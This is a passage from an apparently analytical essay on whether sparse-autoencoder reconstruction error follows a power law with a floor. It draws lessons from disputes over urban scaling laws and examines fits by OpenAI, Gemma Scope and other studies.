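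They also tested both curves outside the fitted range, by fitting them to the number of murders in Brazil's metropolitan areas and using them to predict the number in smaller municipalities. The power law did reasonably well, but the logarithmic curve did badly because it predicted no murders in places with fewer than 14,454 people.

This is much better evidence than a high R², and it counts against the logarithmic curve. It doesn't test the logistic curve, because Bettencourt and colleagues compared only the other two. It also extends the curves to places smaller than those in the fit, so it doesn't show whether the trend continues in cities larger than any yet built. A planner wants to extend an autoencoder curve upwards, to sizes larger than those in the fit.

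### Where a city ends

So far the list of cities has been fixed, but it depends on where each city's boundary is drawn. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) tested how much this choice matters in England and Wales. They started from 8,850 small census areas and joined neighbouring ones whose population density exceeded a threshold. They then added the areas from which enough people commuted into each cluster. By varying the thresholds and the minimum population, they produced more than 20,000 versions of the list of cities and fitted scaling laws across them.

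Most quantities grew in proportion to population wherever the city boundaries were drawn. Total income had an exponent of 1.00, although according to the American results it should have grown faster than population. Exponents that differed from 1 tended to change with the definition of a city. The area of green space had an exponent of 0.95 for cities without their commuter areas and 1.23 with them, and neither confidence interval includes 1. The first figure implies that larger cities have less green space per person, and the second implies that they have more.

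The finding for patents depended on the minimum city size. Among cities of more than 10,000 people, larger cities had more patents per person. When Arcaute and colleagues raised the minimum to 50,000, they could no longer rule out that patents were simply proportional to population. Researchers commonly use either minimum, so two careful teams could publish different conclusions from the same records.

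Bettencourt and colleagues accept that boundaries matter. They showed algebraically that splitting a city or merging it with another can pull the exponent towards 1, so badly drawn boundaries might explain some of the proportional results. But Arcaute's team also used the conventional boundary, which includes areas where at least 30 percent of commuters travel to the city, and income still grew in proportion. (Hyejin Youn co-wrote both papers.) The disagreement may instead reflect a real difference between countries, since London dominates England and Wales more than any single city dominates the United States.

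### Tests for a power-law relation

Five tests from these disputes apply to relations between variables as well as to distributions: how wide a range the data cover, whether other shapes fit as well, whether the fit predicts held-out data, whether it holds when definitions change, and whether a mechanism explains it.

A common rule of thumb for range asks for a straight line over at least two orders of magnitude on both axes. People tend to forget the vertical one. US cities differ enormously in population, but the highest output per person is only 5.2 times the lowest. Shalizi gives a starker example from a study of how fast people walk in 15 cities, towns and villages, where average speeds ran from 0.7 to 1.8 metres per second. The original researchers drew a logarithmic curve through the data and a later team drew a power law. Both looked fine, and at most one can be right. (Under OpenAI's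 formula with k = 32, making a dictionary 128 times larger lowers the error by less than a third.)

At least one rival curve should behave differently outside the range of the data, for example by levelling off sooner. Fitting a flexible curve with no set formula also helps show how much size could explain at best. For the American cities, such a curve reached an R² of only 0.29, which left little room for one formula to fit much better than another. Simulating data from a rival curve and fitting the favoured law to them, as Shalizi did, shows whether the rival could have produced the published exponent.

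Held-out data are useful only if they resemble the cases the forecast is for. Shalizi repeatedly left out a random sixth of the cities and predicted them from the rest. The typical errors, on a logarithmic scale, ranged only from 0.231 to 0.236 across all the curves. But the omitted cities had others of similar size on either side, so this tested only interpolation. Koriagin and colleagues predicted their largest dictionary from the smaller ones, which is closer to what a planner needs.

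Changing a definition can reverse a conclusion as well as alter the estimated exponent. According to *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024), a review of the field, redrawing city boundaries has in some cases changed whether a quantity grows faster or slower than population. An analyst can therefore repeat the fit under every reasonable definition and report the spread of exponents, which is often wider than the confidence interval from any one fit. For a sparse autoencoder, one alternative definition would count only the working latents.

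Showing that size causes the relation is the hardest test for a power-law claim, because the relation can be real and have another cause. Shalizi added four industries' shares of each city's economy, including those of finance and professional services, to his model of output per person. The exponent for population was then −0.003, with a standard error of 0.028, and dropping population from the model made its predictions no worse. Large cities may be more productive because specialized firms gather in them, in which case adding people without those firms would do little for output per person.

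Shalizi contrasts this with biology, where theories of how organisms distribute resources through their bodies give a reason to expect power laws in body size. The relation between an animal's size and its metabolic rate also holds over a very wide range. Bettencourt and colleagues replied that cities now have a theory too, based on social and infrastructure networks, which predicts an exponent of about 1.17 for social and economic quantities. That is slightly above Shalizi's interval for output and well above the 1.06 they found for personal income. They attributed the lower income figure partly to government payments that shift money from richer cities to poorer ones.

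## Do the data single out a power law with a floor?

Reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow, but it is less clear that it follows a power law with a floor, A n^(−a) + B. OpenAI's joint formula for GPT-4 is the best case to test, because later papers borrow its form and its coefficients are public. The answer depends on the range of the data and on the rival curves.

### The range of the measurements

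In the plot of the joint fit, Gao and colleagues label the size axis at 10,000 and 100,000 latents and the error axis at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. Their learning-rate sweep used dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents, so a reasonable guess is that the joint fit covers 2,048 to 131,072 latents, or 1.8 factors of ten. That nearly meets the rule of thumb of two factors of ten.

The vertical axis covers a much narrower range. At k = 32, the formula gives an error of 0.631 at the small end of that range and 0.419 at the large end, a ratio of 1.5. At k = 512, the ratio is 1.9. Across all sparsities, the highest error is only 2.3 times the lowest, or about a third of an order of magnitude.

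OpenAI's other fit, of error against compute, covers a wider horizontal range. Its axis marks run from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, a factor of 10,000. Over that range, the fitted error falls only from 0.41 to 0.24.

When a quantity changes this little, most curves that fall smoothly look alike. Shalizi's data on American cities had a wider vertical range, and three different curves still fitted them almost equally well.

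### Three curves through the same points

This example assumes that the published formula is exactly right at k = 32. The plain power law, with no floor, that matches it at 2,048 and 131,072 latents is 1.34 n^(−0.099). The example compares formulas and is not a new fit to OpenAI's measurements. The last column of the table shows another alternative without a floor, explained below.

| Dictionary size | Published curve, floor 0.199 | Plain power law | Two power laws, no floor |
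|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| 16,384 | 0.507 | 0.514 | 0.507 |
| 131,072 | 0.419 | 0.419 | 0.419 |
| 16.8 million | 0.299 | 0.260 | 0.292 |
| 1.07 billion | 0.250 | 0.172 | 0.229 |
| 1.1 trillion | 0.215 | 0.087 | 0.164 |

Between 2,048 and 131,072 latents, the plain power law stays within 1.4 percent of the published curve. At 1.1 trillion latents, it predicts less than half the error that the published curve does.

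The two agree closely inside the range because the published curve bends very slowly. Its slope on logarithmic axes is the exponent, 0.163, multiplied by the reducible share of the error. That share is 68 percent at 2,048 latents and 53 percent at 131,072, so the slope falls only from 0.111 to 0.085. A straight line with a slope of 0.099 is about midway between these.

A straight line can have a high R² even when the underlying curve bends. If seven dictionaries, one at each doubling from 2,048 to 131,072, had errors exactly on the published curve, the best straight line through them on logarithmic axes would have an R² above 0.998 and miss no point by more than 0.8 percent. If repeated runs differed by 1 percent, these seven points would not be enough to reject the straight line.

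The difference matters most when a planner starts from a target error and works out the dictionary size needed to reach it. For an error of 0.25, the published curve predicts about 1.07 billion latents and the plain power law about 25 million. For an error of 0.15, the plain power law predicts about 4.4 billion, while the published curve predicts that no dictionary is large enough.

A floor is hardest to detect at k = 32. The same construction misses the published curve in the middle of the range by 2.6 percent at k = 128 and by 4.2 percent at k = 512. The joint fit pools five sparsities, so it has more chance of detecting a bend than a fit to any one of them. The bend is probably real, because the floor improved OpenAI's fits, though Gao and colleagues don't say by how much.

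But the curve could bend without having a floor. Gao and colleagues suspect that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the less structured ones have smaller exponents. As a check, they trained autoencoders with k = 32 on random noise with 768 entries per vector, the same number as in GPT-2 small's activations. Error fell roughly as n^(−0.04) for the noise and n^(−0.26) for the activations. When the dictionary grows 64-fold, a component with an exponent of 0.04 shrinks by only 15 percent, so it would be easy to mistake for a constant within the measured range.

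The last column of the table replaces the floor with such a component. The error is then the sum of two power laws, with exponents of 0.206 and 0.04, which I chose to match the published curve at 2,048, 16,384 and 131,072 latents.

Between those sizes, the two curves differ by at most 0.05 percent, a gap no realistic experiment could detect. Beyond that range, the error keeps falling slowly and has no lower limit.

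Larger dictionaries would help separate the curves. At 16.8 million latents and k = 32, the published curve and the plain power law differ by 13 percent, so one converged run would probably be enough to tell them apart. If the number of training tokens keeps growing as n^0.65, that run would take about 3,000 times the compute of a converged run with 131,072 latents. OpenAI's own dictionary of about 16.8 million latents never reached convergence. Telling a floor from a slow second power law is harder, since they differ by only 2 percent at 16.8 million latents and 8 percent at a billion.

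### Evidence for a power law and for a floor

Research on language models gives better support for both parts of the formula. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers to predict the next step of random walks on networks and to predict ordinary text. They cite Clauset and colleagues' work on power-law distributions as a reason to check their fits, and compare each power law with an exponential curve, a + b e^(−cx). Both curves have three constants and level off, so neither is more flexible.

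The power law fit much better. Its mean squared error was typically 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception. For a two-layer transformer trained on text, its error was about 11 times smaller when model size varied and about 53 times smaller when the amount of data varied.

An exponential would probably fit sparse autoencoders poorly too. If it is made to match OpenAI's published curve at 2,048, 16,384 and 131,072 latents with k = 32, it is off by about 5 percent at sizes between the last two. It also levels off almost at once, so it is easy to rule out, and its poor fit is little evidence against functions that bend gently, such as the sum of two power laws.

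Barkeshli and colleagues also found that omitting the floor can make the fitted exponent less than half as large as it should be. For six models from the Pythia family, all trained on 300 billion tokens, leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and raised the mean squared error of the fit almost tenfold. They conclude that a real scaling law should usually look curved on logarithmic axes, and that a straight line is a warning sign.

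The k = 32 example shows the same bias, with an exponent of 0.099 for the plain power law and 0.163 for the published curve. If sparse autoencoders do have floors, then papers that fit a power law without one are reporting exponents that are too small. Zaher and colleagues had to omit the floor at most layers of the Gemma models, and they note that omitting it is a good approximation when the floor is small compared with the reducible error. That condition fails for GPT-4 at k = 32 and 131,072 latents, where the formula gives a floor of 0.199 and a reducible error of 0.220.

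A language model's loss has a floor because nobody can predict text perfectly. That reason doesn't apply to an autoencoder, which is given the activation it has to rebuild. The language-model results are a good reason to include a floor in the autoencoder fit, but they can't show that the fitted constant is a true limit.

### Two floors for one model

OpenAI's compute fit for GPT-4 has a floor of 0.09, about half the floor in the joint fit. The two floors contradict each other only if the fits describe the same thing, which needs to be checked first.

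The joint fit and the compute plot differ in at least two ways. Only the joint fit is limited to converged dictionaries. Sparsity also affects the floor, and the compute plot's caption doesn't give one.

But sparsity can't explain the gap. For the joint formula to give a floor of 0.09, k would have to be about 360,000, far beyond the small values for which the formula holds.

Stopping training early doesn't explain the difference either, since with unlimited compute both curves should approach the same limit at a given sparsity. At least one of the fitted floors must be a wrong estimate of that limit, even if each formula fits its own measurements well.

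The compute data don't seem to fix the floor tightly either. A curve with a higher floor of 0.157, the joint formula's value at k = 512, can match the published compute fit at the two outermost marks on its axis if the other two constants are adjusted. Between those marks, it stays within about 2.5 percent of the published curve. A curve with no floor, matched the same way, stays within about 1.5 percent. For a budget equal to all of GPT-4's pretraining compute, the predicted error is 0.18 with the higher floor, 0.15 with the published floor and 0.12 with no floor.

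*Ambiguous Fits* describes the general problem.

 

*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that when several sets of constants fit the measurements equally well, the choice of optimizer determines which set the researcher gets. The reported floor may then depend as much on the fitting software as on the subject model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, adds that an error in the floor also distorts the exponent. It recommends fitting the curve to smaller runs and checking it against a larger one.

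### The same formula on another model

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted an extended version of OpenAI's formula to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They wanted to shrink a trained autoencoder without retraining it, so they ranked its latents by average squared activation and kept only the first g, a number they call the granularity. For example, a dictionary with n = 65,536 and g = 16,384 has lost three-quarters of its latents.

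Their formula for the error is

L(n, k, g) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + β_g log g + γ_n log k · log n + γ_g log k · log g) + exp(ζ + η log k)

with α = −3.60, β_k = 0.69, β_n = 0.19, β_g = 0.08, γ_n = 0.02, γ_g = −0.10, ζ = −2.13 and η = −0.13. The fit has an R² of 0.978 on logarithmic axes.

Both coefficients that involve n are positive here, while both are negative in OpenAI's formula. The granularity explains why larger dictionaries appear to do worse here. With g fixed, a larger n means cutting away more of the dictionary. Large dictionaries also tend to split one feature among several latents, as Peter and Søgaard note, so any fixed number of latents covers less.

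For a fair comparison with OpenAI, we set g equal to n, so that no latents are missing. The coefficients then combine into an exponent of 0.08 log k − 0.27.

| k | Exponent, Gemma 2 2B | Exponent, GPT-4 | Floor, Gemma 2 2B | Floor, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 512 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The signs now agree, but the numbers don't. Gemma's floors are about a third of GPT-4's, and its exponent at k = 64 is also about a third. Below k = 29 or so, the Gemma exponent turns negative, and the formula predicts that larger dictionaries reconstruct worse. (Peter and Søgaard trained with k of 64 or more, and rounding in the printed coefficients could shift these exponents by several hundredths.)

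Some of this may reflect real differences, since the activations come from an early layer of a much smaller model. Training length probably matters too. Peter and Søgaard trained on 50 million tokens, while Gao and colleagues needed at least 600 million for every dictionary in their learning-rate sweep to converge. If the larger dictionaries were further from convergence, the exponent would come out too small.

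The fit also has eight constants but covers only three dictionary sizes, from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a fourfold range. Elsewhere in the paper, Peter and Søgaard reduce k in proportion to g. If they did the same for this fit, k and g often changed together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The formula follows the measurements fairly closely, with an R² of 0.978, but the straight line in the k = 32 example had a higher R² despite having the wrong shape.

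### How error grows with distance

Even with the right formula, a forecast gets worse as it moves away from the data. If the fitted exponent is off by a small amount δ, the forecast at a size n is off by a factor of (n/n₀)^δ, where n₀ is a size near the middle of the data. With δ = 0.01, each further factor of ten in size shifts the forecast by about another 2.3 percent. Zhao and Ren (2026) illustrate this with artificial data in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, and add that estimating the floor makes the forecast even more uncertain.

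The seven imaginary dictionaries show how large this effect is. Suppose the plain power law is true and each measured error has 1 percent random noise. The middle column below gives the standard error of the forecast. The last column shows how far the plain power law falls below the published curve.

| Dictionary size | Standard error of the forecast | Gap between the two curves |
|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million | 2% | 13% |
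| 1.07 billion | 3% | 31% |
| 1.1 trillion | 5% | 60% |

The standard error grows slowly and stays small, but it is calculated as if the formula were right. The uncertainty about the formula is 6 to 12 times larger, so an error bar from a single formula would make a distant forecast look far more reliable than it is.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) fitted separate scaling laws to independent samples, each with 128 training runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted laws agreed well near the data, and small-scale laws extrapolated successfully across a factor of ten. Further out, their forecasts diverged, because distant forecasts depend mostly on the estimated floor, and those estimates varied wildly. The paper concludes that floor estimates are unreliable until the curve has visibly begun to level off.

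That matches the k = 32 example. At 1.3 million latents, ten times the largest size in the assumed range, all three curves give errors between 0.33 and 0.35, so the choice of formula hardly matters for a forecast that close to the range.

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticizes the usual practice of reporting one best-fitting curve, since extrapolation is inherently uncertain. A Bayesian method instead gives a range of plausible continuations, though the width of that range depends on which curves the researcher considered plausible beforehand. *Detectability limits of scaling laws* (2026) studies cities and other systems that grow over time, and derives the smallest difference between exponents that any method could detect in a given data set. A similar calculation for autoencoders would show whether a planned set of runs could distinguish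 between two theories.

### Curves with a break

So far, every rival has had an exponent that stays constant or drifts gradually. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula in which the exponent can change at particular sizes. With one such break, it is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The reducible part falls as x^(−c₀) well below the size d and as x^(−(c₀ + c₁)) well above it. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and a is the floor.

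The researchers fitted this formula and four others to results from smaller training sets, then used them to predict results for larger ones. The broken law gave the best prediction on 50 of 72 image-classification tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks. A power law with a floor was best on only three of the image tasks and one of the language tasks.

Those totals make the ordinary formula look worse than it is for our purposes. Most of the tasks measured how often a model gave wrong answers, which can change abruptly with scale. Reconstruction error is more like a language model's prediction loss. In all five comparisons that used prediction loss, the power law with a floor predicted the held-out losses to within 0.2 percent, about as well as the broken law. The plain power law missed by 0.6 to 1.7 percent. This is good evidence for including a floor when extrapolating a smooth loss over a moderate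 range.

A broken law with one break has six constants, compared with three for a power law with a floor, and a broken law with enough breaks can fit any smooth curve. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about the underlying shape, so broken laws have to be judged by how well they predict held-out data. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the approach to several inputs at once, such as model size, data and learning rate, and again found that it extrapolated more accurately than simpler formulas. Autoencoder error also depends on several inputs, but fitting a formula with that many constants would require far more runs than the published studies contain.

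No formula can predict a sharp break that lies well beyond the data. Caballero, Gupta and their co-authors showed this with a transformer learning to add four-digit numbers. Its performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate the curve only after including runs with at least 720 examples. When they simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had unlimited repetitions, they still needed data from about 415 examples onwards.

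For autoencoders, the trend in training tokens must stop holding at some unknown size, and nobody knows whether the error curve will bend sharply there.

### Missing details

Repeating these comparisons requires the measurements and a description of the fit. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling in machine learning and found that many omit this information. Of these papers, 45 put numbers on a scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 provided the measured scores or the trained models.

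Many papers didn't state how many data points they used. Among those that did, the number ranged from 4 to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. Li and colleagues also found no consensus on how far beyond the data a scaling law remains accurate.

OpenAI's paper does better than many of these, because it describes the training in detail and the team released its code and a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small. For GPT-4, though, the paper gives the coefficients of the joint formula without standard errors and shows the measurements only as points on a plot. Readers could estimate values from the plot, but the difference between a floor and no floor at k = 32 is about 1 percent, which is probably too small to detect that way. GPT-2 small is more practical to test, because anyone can train more dictionaries on it and repeat each run to measure the noise.

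## Does a law fitted at one layer hold for other layers and models?

OpenAI fitted its formula to activations from a single layer of GPT-4. A planner would want to use it at other layers and for models not yet built. The curve could have a different level in those cases, with error higher or lower by the same factor at every dictionary size. It could also have a different slope, with error falling faster or more slowly as the dictionary grows.

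Changes in the coefficient and the exponent have very different effects on the number of latents needed. If the reducible error is A n^(−a) with a = 0.16, a 10 percent higher A means that reaching any given error takes about 1.8 times as many latents. If the exponent drops from 0.16 to 0.14 instead, the increase in latents depends on the target and grows as the target gets harder. Halving the reducible error then takes 141 times as many latents rather than 76, and quartering it takes about 20,000 times as many rather than 5,800.

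### Sixty-eight layers of Gemma 2

Zaher and colleagues carried out the first scaling study across layers. They used 844 autoencoders from the public collection described in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). Of these, 312 cover the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 532 cover the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. All use the JumpReLU activation rule.

At each layer, the team fitted OpenAI's formula without its floor and took the exponent at k = 50. The exponent is high at the input, falls to a low in the middle layers, peaks about five-sixths of the way through the model and falls again at the end. Across three layers of the 2B model, it ranges from 0.12 to 0.23, so doubling the dictionary size cuts the error by 8 percent at one layer and 15 percent at another.

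A newer model shows a similar drop towards the middle. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists errors for Gemma 3 1B at two dictionary sizes, which is enough to work out a slope:

| Layer | Active latents (L0) | Error, 16,000 latents | Error, 64,000 latents | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20 | 0.080 | 0.068 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 58 | 0.061 | 0.050 | 0.14 |
| 13 | 21 | 0.166 | 0.154 | 0.05 |
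| 13 | 61 | 0.124 | 0.113 | 0.07 |

Layer 13, halfway through the model, has about twice the error of layer 7 and half the slope. The slope is also steeper when more latents are active, as in OpenAI's formula.

### Intrinsic dimension and curvature

Zaher and colleagues think these differences come from the shape that the activations form. A layer's activations may form a manifold, which here would be like a curled sheet of paper but with more dimensions. The sheet sits in a three-dimensional room, but its intrinsic dimension is 2 because an ant on it can move in only two independent directions. Its curvature describes how quickly it bends away from a flat board touching it at one point.

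The team estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each activation and its two nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically 41 percent further away than the first on a two-dimensional surface, but 3.5 percent further on a 20-dimensional one. To measure curvature, they fitted one flat patch to an activation's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest. If the surface is curved, the larger patch misses a greater share of the variation than the smaller one, whereas the shares are about equal if it is flat. At the six layers they studied most closely, the intrinsic dimension was about 15 to 26, although the activation vectors have thousands of entries.

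An autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a flat combination of k directions. When activations have more intrinsic dimensions, there are more directions to cover, so adding latents should reduce the error more slowly. Curvature should add further error, because the gap between a flat piece and a curved surface is proportional to the curvature times the squared distance. The team argues that this leaves a floor on the error whenever k is too small to cover the curvature as well as the directions. In 15 dimensions, covering both would take up to 15 + (15 × 16)/2 = 135 active latents, far more than 50.

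That argument is weaker for very large dictionaries. As latents crowd closer together, each flat piece has less distance to cover and departs less from the surface. Curvature therefore explains a slow decline more easily than a true limit. The team itself claims only that extra latents reduce this error slowly over the sizes people can train. (How an autoencoder shares its latents among several manifolds, the subject of Michaud, Gorton and McGrath's *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), is a question of mechanism.)

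### Predicting the layers left out

Geometry changes steadily with depth in a network, so anything else that changes with depth could look like an effect of geometry. To separate the two, Zaher and colleagues divided the layers into four blocks of adjacent layers and predicted each block's exponents from the other three. They also dropped the layer on either side of the predicted block, so that the prediction couldn't rely on its immediate neighbours. A negative R² in this table means the prediction was worse than guessing the average exponent.

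| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, left-out blocks | 9B, all layers | 9B, left-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, straight line | 0.47 | −1.05 | 0.40 | −1.81 |
| Depth, cubic curve | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, flexible spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Both geometric measures | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

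The depth spline fits best when every layer is included in the fit, but it fails on blocks of layers that are left out. Predictions based on geometry do much better on those blocks, but the comparison favors them because the team measured the geometry of the left-out layers directly, whereas the spline has to extrapolate to them.

In another of their tests, geometry couldn't predict the variation left after the spline had accounted for depth, and depth couldn't predict the variation left after accounting for geometry. Neighbouring layers are also so similar that 26 layers contain far less information than 26 independent measurements would. When the team shifted the exponents along the network relative to the geometry, the true alignment matched better than every shifted one, but with so few possible shifts, the p-values could be no lower than 0.038 and 0.024.

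The most useful result for planning is that the fit transfers between models. A regression fitted to the 2B model predicted the 9B model's exponents with an R² of 0.92 to 0.94, and the reverse prediction reached 0.97 to 0.99. If this held widely, a laboratory could record some activations from a new model and estimate its exponents before training any autoencoders. So far it has worked between two models of one family, with autoencoders from one recipe, and it predicts the slope but not the level.

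### Rate and floor on synthetic manifolds

Layers with high curvature also tend to have high intrinsic dimension, so the Gemma data can't separate the effects of the two. Zaher and colleagues therefore built 150 artificial manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. Each began as a flat patch with 4 to 16 dimensions, and the team bent all but 13 by adding waves of varying height. They trained TopK autoencoders with k = 32 and five dictionary sizes from 256 to 4,096, using the same stopping rule for every size.

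They analysed the 113 bent manifolds with at least 7 dimensions, because 32 active latents can cover the bends in manifolds with fewer dimensions. Intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 82 percent of the variation in slope, and curvature alone for 9 percent. Curvature accounted for 51 percent of the variation in error at 4,096 latents, and intrinsic dimension for 23 percent. The team treats the error at 4,096 latents as a stand-in for the floor and concludes that intrinsic dimension sets the rate of improvement and curvature sets the floor.

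The finding about the rate is convincing because the experiment varied dimension independently and trained every size in the same way. The finding about the floor is less convincing because the error at one size would also be higher if the whole curve had moved up, with no floor. A higher floor should also flatten the measured slope, which is how the team explains curvature's effect in Gemma, but curvature was only weakly related to the slope here. These results fit an upward shift of the whole curve at least as well as a higher floor. The autoencoders rebuilt the flat manifolds almost perfectly, but that doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, since 32 active latents are more than enough for a flat space with at most 16 dimensions.

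### Two sizes at most layers

The Gemma study covers a narrower range of dictionary sizes than OpenAI's. Most layers have only two sizes, 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the 2B model and 16,000 and 128,000 for the 9B model. A power law can be fitted through any two points, so the data from these layers can't show whether one holds.

Only six layers have enough dictionary sizes to estimate a floor, and some barely do. Two of the three in the 9B model have only three sizes to fit a curve that has three constants at any one sparsity. Before fitting, Zaher and colleagues removed points where a larger dictionary did worse or where the curve steepened with size. This removed 19 of the 212 points, mostly from the two largest sizes. They did so because such points conflict with every version of the formula, but that makes them the most important points to keep when testing it. Dropping the points where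 the curve steepens also favours a floor, because a curve with a floor has to flatten.

At five of the six layers, a law with a floor scored better than the alternatives, including a sum of two power laws. The score penalizes each extra constant, so the sum of two power laws would score worse even if it fitted equally well. In both models, the fitted floors rank in the same order as curvature and intrinsic dimension, which the team calls suggestive. With three layers in each model, random rankings would match in both models 1 time in 36.

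The larger dictionaries may also have had too little training. Those with 16,000 latents received 4 billion tokens, those with 32,000 to 524,000 received 8 billion, and those with a million received 16 billion. If 4 billion tokens were enough for 16,000 latents, OpenAI's rule for convergence implies that a million latents would need about 60 billion, and that the 128,000-latent dictionaries received about half of what they needed. The curves from Koriagin and colleagues' short runs on Llama flattened for this reason, and some of the apparent floor in Gemma may have the same cause. At the first two layers of the 9B model, the larger dictionary even had a higher error than the smaller one at k = 50.

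Measuring error on Wikipedia articles instead of general web text typically changed the exponents by less than 0.005. They were more stable in this respect than some of the exponents fitted to city data, which shifted when researchers moved the city boundaries.

### The match with GPT-4

Zaher and colleagues note that Gemma's exponent peaks at the same relative depth as OpenAI's GPT-4 layer, where it is within about 0.03 of OpenAI's 0.181. They call this match suggestive and say that it is based on a single layer.

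But the two exponents aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's describes only the error above the floor, while Gemma's describes the total error. A straight line through OpenAI's curve at 16,384 and 131,072 latents has a slope of 0.10 at k = 50, compared with about 0.15 for Gemma's peak. The exponents also differ when both fits include a floor. At the three layers of the 2B model where the team could fit one, the exponents are 0.38 to 0.40, more than twice OpenAI's.

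Even for Gemma 2 2B, different groups have fitted different exponents. Peter and Søgaard's exponent of 0.06 at k = 64 comes from an early layer and from autoencoders trained on about 1 percent as many tokens as the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries. Nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the layer and how much to the training, so a planner shouldn't treat any of these exponents as a fixed property of the subject model.

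### Larger subject models

The main evidence on model size comes from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that larger models need more latents to reach the same error and have worse exponents, meaning that error falls more slowly as latents are added. They made the comparison at k = 32, on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, up to GPT-4 itself.

The evidence is one plot and a short paragraph. The text omits the number of models the team compared, their sizes and their exponents, and it gives no formula that includes model size. A planner can learn the direction of the trend from this evidence but can't calculate how many latents a model ten times the size of GPT-4 would need.

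A fixed k of 32 may also be too small for large models, which have longer activation vectors and probably more features present at once. *ScopeSAE* (2026) instead raises k with the length of the activation vector, across four Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In OpenAI's formula, doubling k raises the exponent by about 0.03, so a larger k could offset some of the loss. But doubling k also doubles the number of active latents to interpret on every token.

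The Gemma results suggest that model size could affect the exponents through the geometry of the activations. The regression from the 2B model hardly overestimated the larger Gemma model's exponents, but it would have if those exponents were worse for a reason unrelated to geometry. Larger models in the GPT-4 series may have activations with more dimensions or more curvature, though nobody has published those measurements.

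Comparisons between existing autoencoders don't settle the question. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) compared one autoencoder each from Pythia 70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and found better reconstruction in the larger models. But the share of latents active on a token was more than 100 times higher for the largest model than for the smallest. That difference could easily account for the result, which the paper itself attributes to sparsity. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) found the best reconstruction in the smallest of its Qwen3.5 models, but it applied dictionaries to the models' output weights, so it is only indirect evidence about activations.

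Error levels from different collections are also hard to compare. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports errors of about 14 percent for Gemma 3 models with dictionaries of 16,384 latents, and about 34 percent for Qwen3-8B with a dictionary four times larger. The Qwen dictionary came from the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers every layer of seven models. Its data can't isolate how error changes with dictionary size in any of them, because five of the models have only one dictionary size each, and in the other two, dictionary size and k change together.

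The best material for a proper test is already public. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released autoencoders for five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has two dictionary sizes. Four layers in each model, at matching depths, have four sizes from 16,000 to a million latents at each of three sparsities, giving 240 combinations for the residual stream. The paper doesn't fit a scaling law to these autoencoders, but anyone could use them to estimate how the exponent changes over a hundredfold range of model size. Training length would still need checking, and the largest of these models is probably far smaller than those a safety planner worries about. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists the two Gemma Scope collections as the main open resources for models above 10 billion parameters.

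### Activation rules and other settings

The slope also depends on the activation rule, which determines which of the autoencoder's latents are active. Gao and colleagues found that, with 128 latents active on average, error fell faster with dictionary size under TopK than under ReLU, so TopK's advantage grew with scale. They then fixed which latents were active and adjusted only their values to minimize reconstruction error. This closed part of the gap, so the shrinking of values under ReLU explains only some of it. They didn't report a slope for JumpReLU, so nobody knows how much of the difference between GPT-4 and Gemma comes from the activation rule.

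The general trend, that larger dictionaries preserve more of the language model's performance, is more dependable. *SAEBench* (2025) compared several designs with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and the trend generally held in every design when the rebuilt activations replaced the real ones. There are exceptions outside the residual stream. For the outputs of attention layers in Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that dictionaries with 65,000 latents preserved performance less consistently than those with 16,000.

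A layer's depth is a poor guide to how much error to expect in a new model. In GPT-2 small, error is lowest in the early layers and rises until near the end, while in Gemma 2 it peaks around the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Less is Enough* (2026) found higher error at layer 8 than at layers 16 or 24.

Gao and colleagues also found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because more features are present at those positions. Their passages were only 64 tokens long, so the published curve for GPT-4 may be too optimistic for long documents.

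### Changes in level and slope

| Change | Level of error | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| More active latents | Lower | Steeper |
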